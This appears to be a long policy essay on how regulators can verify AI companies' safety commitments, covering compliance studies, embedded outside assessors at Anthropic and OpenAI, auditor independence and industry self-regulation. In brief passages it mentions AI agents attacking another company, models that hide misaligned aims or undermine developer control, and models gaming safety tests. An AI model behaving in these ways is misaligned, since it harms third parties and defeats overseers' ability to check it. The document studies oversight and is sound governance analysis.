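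The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, took the top six places. They are also among the largest developers, with more staff to document their work, so the ranking does not show that membership improved their conduct.

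Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. That commitment had three indicators, so the companies together satisfied about 8 of a possible 48. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, and does not prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. They also have good reasons to be discreet about security, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. A company might guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. In a separate case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but, as Zhang and colleagues note, did not publish the results.

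A regulator can infer more from a company's silence when most companies that keep their promises publish evidence of it, so a general expectation to publish makes silence more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies protect their model weights properly, that 30 per cent of those publish evidence, and that none of the others can. A company that publishes nothing still has a 41 per cent chance of being one that protects its weights. If 90 per cent of the companies that protect their weights published evidence, that chance would fall to 9 per cent.

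Wang and colleagues suggest creating that expectation by having companies report what they have done about each part of a promise, perhaps six months after making it. They would also like promises to be tailored to the companies that sign them and to specify in advance what evidence would count as success.

The scores are two years old and may be too generous as well as too harsh. A company earned a point by documenting a practice, but Wang and colleagues could not check whether the practice worked.

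### What the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a newer study by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

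A young industry is likely to score low when measured against older ones, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice found at any rival on each of the 65 criteria.

| Area | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
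| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where it is also hardest to excuse, because naming an executive responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough. The median score for having one was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. That result is more damaging for an outsider trying to identify a breach, because it leaves words such as "severe" open to interpretation.

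Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account. They acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that their method measures the presence of commitments more than their quality. A careful company with a badly written framework would therefore score poorly.

The promise that companies made in Seoul to publish a framework is much easier to check, because a missing document proves a breach. Yet the eight signatories that missed the deadline do not appear to have suffered for it, even though anyone could have discovered the breach online.

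### When the law requires disclosure and nobody enforces it

Clinical trials offer a larger test of whether visibility is enough. Companies and universities that run them have an incentive to hide disappointing results, which can mislead doctors about whether a treatment works. A 2007 US law therefore requires sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors must also register each trial near its start, so outsiders can see which results are overdue. Officials can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day.

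In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in The Lancet, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results had fallen due since early 2018. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and by September 2019 they had posted them for 64 per cent. Compliance had not been improving, and the government had not imposed any fines. The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the reporting requirement, sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021.

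In the earlier inequality, C ≤ p(F + R), detection (p) was almost certain, but the expected fine (F) was close to zero. That left the harm to the sponsor's reputation (R), which for most trials was not enough to get the results out on time. Posting results also costs much less than delaying an AI model. If so many sponsors fail to post results even when breaches are public, a regulator should not expect publicity alone to make AI companies keep a commitment to delay a model.

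The study also gives some reason for optimism about AI. The odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for industry sponsors than for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside government, and sponsors with many trials reported on time far more often than those with few. Much of the failure may therefore have come from disorganisation rather than concealment. Frontier AI companies are few, rich and closely watched, so they should find it easier to meet a clear reporting duty than a small hospital would.

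However, AI companies have no equivalent of the trial register. DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because they knew which trials existed. An outsider who reads a system card does not know how many tests the company started, so they cannot tell whether it dropped any. Companies could create a register by listing their tests in advance, confidentially where necessary, and later recording each result or explaining why there was none.

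### Secrets, dangerous details and good writing

Companies object that disclosure would help their rivals, and they have a point, particularly about AI-accelerated research, where evidence of danger often also describes how to make AI progress faster. When METR assessed that acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Publishing it might have increased the risk METR was assessing.

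This justifies withholding details from the public, but not from everyone. A company can give a regulator the full text while publishing the conclusions and marking what it has cut. METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. Some secrecy is hard to defend on commercial grounds. Five of the sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study had published some evidence of how they protect their model weights. The other eleven could probably have confirmed that they had a programme for detecting insider threats without telling competitors anything useful.

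Dangerous information is harder to disclose. A company that published the exact questions on which its model gave useful help with a pathogen would be giving out part of that help. It can report that specialists found the answers useful without publishing them, but then readers have to trust the specialists. Weaknesses in safeguards are easier to disclose, because most of the danger passes once the company has fixed them. Anthropic closed the gap on its contractor platforms in April and described it in August, when an attacker could no longer use it.

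Critics also object that disclosure rewards good writing. A company could raise its score in the SaferAI study by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without hiring more testers. Scorers can limit this by giving credit for claims that someone could later prove false, such as the date of a test or the name of the person who can stop a release. Good writing also has some value, because employees and regulators can hold a company to a precise promise.

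Companies can also be hurt by disclosing honestly. Anthropic found and admitted a gap in its safeguards and got a headline about 133 million unfiltered conversations, while a rival that never looked for such a gap got none. If customers and officials judge companies by how many failures they admit, companies will learn to look less hard for them. The EU's Code of Practice reduces this risk slightly by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could go further by treating a lapse more leniently when the company found and reported it promptly, and more severely when someone else did.

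Such leniency needs limits, because companies tend to judge their own work generously. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy. Anthropic judged that all its lapses posed minimal risk, which may be true, but outsiders could not repeat the tests to check.

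### What staff can add

Employees can notice what a published report leaves out. The August risk report gave a single rating for misalignment risk, but the review by Anthropic's own model revealed that senior people had argued for different ratings. To find out about such disagreements, a regulator could ask for the internal feedback that Anthropic already collects on each risk report and passes to its board and trust.

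Anthropic also has a procedure for staff to report suspected breaches of its policy. They can report anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

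If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public, so outsiders may never hear about it. Publishing how many reports it receives and how many it confirms would reveal few secrets. A low number of reports would be ambiguous, though, since it could mean that the company keeps its promises or that its staff are afraid to report violations.

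A lapse is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent, but if 20 know, it is about 18 per cent. Restricting sensitive information to fewer employees therefore protects it from thieves and spies but also reduces the number of potential witnesses. These estimates are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another's decisions and many own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

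Staff cannot report what they have not noticed. For most of the eleven months in which the contractor platforms ran without filters, nobody who would have understood the problem seems to have known about it. In a separate failure, Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors on the same platforms had obtained unauthorised access to some of its most capable models. A reporting channel open only to employees would have excluded that tip, so companies should also accept reports from contractors, customers and independent researchers.

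## Outside verification and the independence of the verifier

A company can disclose only the failures it knows about, and it decides how much to say about them. An outside assessor can look for failures the company missed or left out. Outside assessment is the most direct way to raise p, the chance that someone detects a breach, but only if the assessor is free to report what it finds. Suppose an assessor would find 80 per cent of breaches but report only half of those, for fear of losing the company's cooperation. Then p is 40 per cent instead of 80, and the smallest penalty that would make the invented company wait doubles from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

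### How an outside assessment works

AI companies usually choose their own assessors. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. It could refuse because the testing is voluntary. A company with this freedom can favour lenient assessors, which gives assessors who want more work a reason to be lenient.

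*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess AI companies. These contributors know the current terms first-hand, but they also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

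In accounting, the audited company pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explore alternatives urgently. Some AI assessors already refuse fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its largest assessment of 2026, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the company for the access it needs to do the assessment.

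The company then decides what the assessor may see. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before anyone outside can use it. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders would normally have tested the model. Risk also depends on things that no test can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every place where its staff use the model.

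An outside assessor has to ask the company about anything it can't inspect itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it listed the assumptions the safety argument depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust both Anthropic's replies and METR's reading of them.

An assessor also needs a standard. An accountant compares a company's books with rules somebody else wrote, but an AI assessor may have only the company's own claims and policies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check both and also to apply regulations and the industry's best practices. The choice of standard matters for if-then commitments because a company might follow its framework exactly and still be dangerous if its thresholds are too high, or it might break its framework while the risk remains low. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that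 embedded assessors would verify whether Anthropic keeps its commitments. In its main published reviews since then, METR has instead assessed whether Anthropic's account of the risk is right.

The company usually sees a draft before publication. This lets it correct errors and protect secrets, but also press for softer wording or delay a damaging report until after a launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full text to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

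### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they regard as the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's claims, and considers risks across the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety.

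AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor could be sure that the company had not deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet audit at these two levels, partly because the technical tools do not exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran for eleven months without filters against biological weapons, show how the audit levels differ. An auditor examining the public product at AAL-1 could have passed it, because the missing filters were on the contractor platforms. An AAL-2 auditor might have started with a list of every way people could access the models, and a few forbidden test questions on each would have revealed the problem. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the list was complete and that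 nobody had altered the records.

The levels are less useful for an audit that examines a narrow question in depth. An assessor might see almost everything about the pace of a company's research and nothing about its security. A regulator who read only the level could mistake the result for a broad endorsement, so the audit's scope has to appear beside the level.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

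Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside the company in late 2026, but on different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Amodei had earlier compared such teams to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

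A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots that have the most detailed public terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
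|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's power over the report | No veto; can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
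| What the assessor may say about its limits | Whether redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. A company's most capable models may spend months in internal use before they go on sale, and some never do. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them. But customers and governments will learn only about models OpenAI has already released.

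Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

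OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can use what employees say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rule that Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said the company had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to report it. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of reports, but it gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits its conclusions.

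The four assessors also have different jobs. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and check whether training rewards such behaviour and whether monitors could detect it. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it will do little to help a regulator decide whether to believe OpenAI.

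### What METR found

On 20 October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The review fell under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it, but the company did neither.

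Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they had little confidence in its reasons. The report argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The reviewers based their own estimate mainly on the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public.

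For a regulator, the reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement with Anthropic. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much damage, it will rise as they become more capable, even if the company changes nothing else. Someone who read only Anthropic's report might have expected alignment training and monitoring to keep the risk low.

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November, went much deeper. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

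METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

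Anthropic had built its own version of the index, so METR was partly relying on the company's own measure to assess it. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. An assessor who had accepted the company's index would not have found this discrepancy.

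METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Brinsa notes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the acceleration in the August report than less than two. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, despite its doubts about whether they were still below Anthropic's threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's first full risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review in response to Anthropic's planned changes.

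These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. So far, though, METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence while accepting that the overall risk was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism and carry on as before. Regulators have not yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withhold a valuable model.

Because of Anthropic's heavy redactions, readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but they can't judge how much the hidden evidence would have changed their minds.

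The redactions soon caused a dispute with Britain's parliament. On 27 November the House of Commons business and trade committee asked Anthropic about them. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was too commercially sensitive to share even with the committee. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to request a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the information, but not a reason to refuse to share it confidentially.

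Byrne's argument is sound, though a parliamentary committee may not be the best recipient of the full report, since its members are politicians with little technical staff. A regulator with secure premises and a few specialists could read it with less risk of a leak. Without such a reader, no one accountable to the public can check the assessor's judgement.

### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

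The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

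Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor had left (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

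The researchers took their own pollution measurements at plants in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every reported violation was genuine, 52 of every 93 clean reports were wrong.

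Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully for the plants the researchers had assigned them to. Their skill and character were the same in both groups, which suggests that their incentives caused the difference.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. In terms of the earlier inequality, the experiment raised p, and it reduced pollution most where F was already large.

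The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. It also measured something that a second team could remeasure within weeks. Nobody knows how to measure reliably whether a model has hidden aims, so a regulator could not check such a finding by repeating the measurement.

Even so, the AI arrangements of late 2026 share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and can end its access. An AI assessor relies on the company it assesses for further internal documents, much as an auditor in Gujarat relied on the company it audited for the next contract. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It adds that METR has too few staff and is too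 close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges is right about the authority but goes too far in calling METR no meaningful check. METR's public corrections changed what outsiders knew about Anthropic, and expelling an assessor right after a critical report would hurt the company's reputation. But that harm depends on public attention, which Anthropic cannot promise and a regulator cannot rely on.

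Governments could copy most of the Gujarat design. A public body could choose each company's assessor and pay it from a levy on all the companies. It could have a second assessor repeat a random part of the first's work, for instance by rerunning one test in five or rereading a sample of transcripts. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified assessors, but the body could still rotate them so that no assessor depended on one company for future work.

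### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer employs the people who check its designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new design, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own employees for this role. They stayed on its payroll but were supposed to represent the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules.

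Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control program called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated about nine in ten of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, according to a review by the US transportation department's inspector general.

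The House transportation committee described in its final report of September 2020 how information about MCAS failed to reach the FAA. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency.

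Pressure may have contributed. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. But delegation was not the only cause. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a fully independent inspector too.

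METR's staff at Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's delegated employees, because Anthropic does not pay their salaries or decide their promotions. Boeing's delegated employees more closely resemble the AI companies' own risk officers and testing teams, on whom regulators mostly rely today. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for delegated work. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company approves the people whom Transluce sends to assess it. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a regulator could do that screening instead.

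The MCAS case also shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. The FAA had learned about a mild version of the program, and Boeing then built a stronger one. AI companies change their models, filters and monitoring far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions on which its conclusions depend and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might approve a model only while the company keeps a named filter on, and the company would have to report any change.

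### Objections to outside assessment

Few people are qualified to assess frontier AI, and demand is about to grow, because six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors under the federal accord. A single organization, METR, has begun work inside Anthropic and agreed to assess OpenAI. Earlier in the year it also ran the exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. If companies need auditors faster than the field can train them, they may hire people who can complete a checklist but would not notice a badly designed test.

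Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, teams that combine several organisations' expertise, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. These would take years to build. In the meantime, a regulator could reserve the scarcest experts for the hardest questions. Deciding whether a model has hidden aims takes specialists, but a competent security firm could check whether the filters work on every platform or whether the company ran its promised tests on time. Many breaches of an if-then commitment would be simple enough for such a firm to catch.

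Companies also worry about security. Each additional assessor could leak a secret or be exploited by a spy, and one who works with several companies could carry ideas between them. METR (2026) reported in February that it uses background checks, training with mock questioning, and rules that let only the researchers on a project see the model's answers. OpenAI keeps sensitive material on its premises by providing Transluce with company devices and workspace.

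The added risk is small compared with the risk companies already accept. Anthropic may limit the full text of a risk report to as few as 200 employees, and adding six assessors would increase that number by 3 per cent. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire. The objection is stronger against giving assessors the model weights, which few assessments need.

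The risk of false assurance is harder to answer. An assessor's name on a report may persuade the public that someone has shown a model to be safe, when nobody knows how to show that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the methods exist. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Cotra wrote this while working at METR, which would gain from demand for audits, so the warning deserves extra weight.

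Assessors can reduce the danger by saying how they reached their conclusions and how confident they are. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they agreed with Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the support for it. Journalists and officials may still drop the qualifications. A regulator can guard against that by never accepting a verdict of "low risk" without them, and asking the assessor what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it was able to look for that evidence.

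Cotra's objection applies more to certifying safety than to verifying promises. Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is harmless, but an assessor can often establish whether a company did what it promised. The assessor can check the date of a test, read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or try to get past a filter. These findings go out of date quickly. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and within weeks of the review's publication Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

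## Industry bodies that police their members: chemicals and nuclear power

A frontier AI company's competitors understand its work better than most outside assessors do, and they may also suffer if it causes a disaster. An industry body can draw on that knowledge and shared interest by writing safety rules for its members and checking that they follow them. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities each tried this after a disaster. The chemical manufacturers assessed their own compliance and never expelled a member. The nuclear utilities let inspectors into their plants, and a regulator had the power to shut those plants down.

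### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed chemical companies favourably, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Away from the plants, people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful manufacturer could do little to repair its own reputation.

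The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Mandatory programmes like this are unusual because a trade association depends on its members' goodwill and companies can benefit from its lobbying without joining. Nash observes that American associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

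The association's members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes required companies to do certain things but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

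Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. Its board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish, and competition law limits how far rivals may penalise one another. The association relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It brought executives together at meetings where the leading companies could put pressure on the laggards.

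A programme like this can attract companies with poor records, because they gain most from a respectable label and, if nobody inspects them, can get it with little effort. Outsiders may then find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, because all of them can point to the same code.

### Less safe for neighbours, safer for workers?

King and Lenox used a federal register, in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, to test whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

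Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions relative to the rest of their sector more slowly than non-members did. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies had joined or left, so that test had little data to draw on. The study therefore gives no evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that the programme increased it. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

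Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion after examining 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

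To get this figure, they had to separate the effect of joining from the effect of the kind of company that joins. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains one of their methods with an imaginary case. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs the company less, so it joins, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If many such plants then pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely reason.

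The method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. For example, a company might pay for the New Jersey clean-up by cutting its environmental budget in Louisiana, which would make membership look harmful when it was not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for such problems, but no check of this kind is conclusive.

The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

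That estimate is fragile. It only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, and the effect on fatal accidents fails that test. It also implies that member plants would have had accidents in 4.3 per cent of years if they had stayed outside the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. That is a large difference to assume, even though members may well have run more dangerous plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

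In both studies, the statistical corrections reversed the raw comparison. Members' air pollution, adjusted for plant size, fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for other companies, but the corrected result was unfavourable to the programme. The corrected result for accidents was favourable, although members had them in 1.59 per cent of plant-years, against 1.12 per cent for non-members. The corrections may be right, since companies that join differ from those that do not. But a regulator should put little trust in the direction of these results and even less in their size.

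Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a convincing reason why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents expose the company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals on the federal register were legal to release. In the earlier inequality, safety therefore had a low C and a high expected loss from a breach, while pollution had the reverse.

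The commitments in a voluntary AI code would probably divide in the same way. A company already has good reasons to protect its model weights from theft, so a code that keeps its executives thinking about security could do some good at little cost. Holding back a finished model is more like installing pollution equipment, because it is expensive for the company and most of the benefit goes to other people.

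### What certification added

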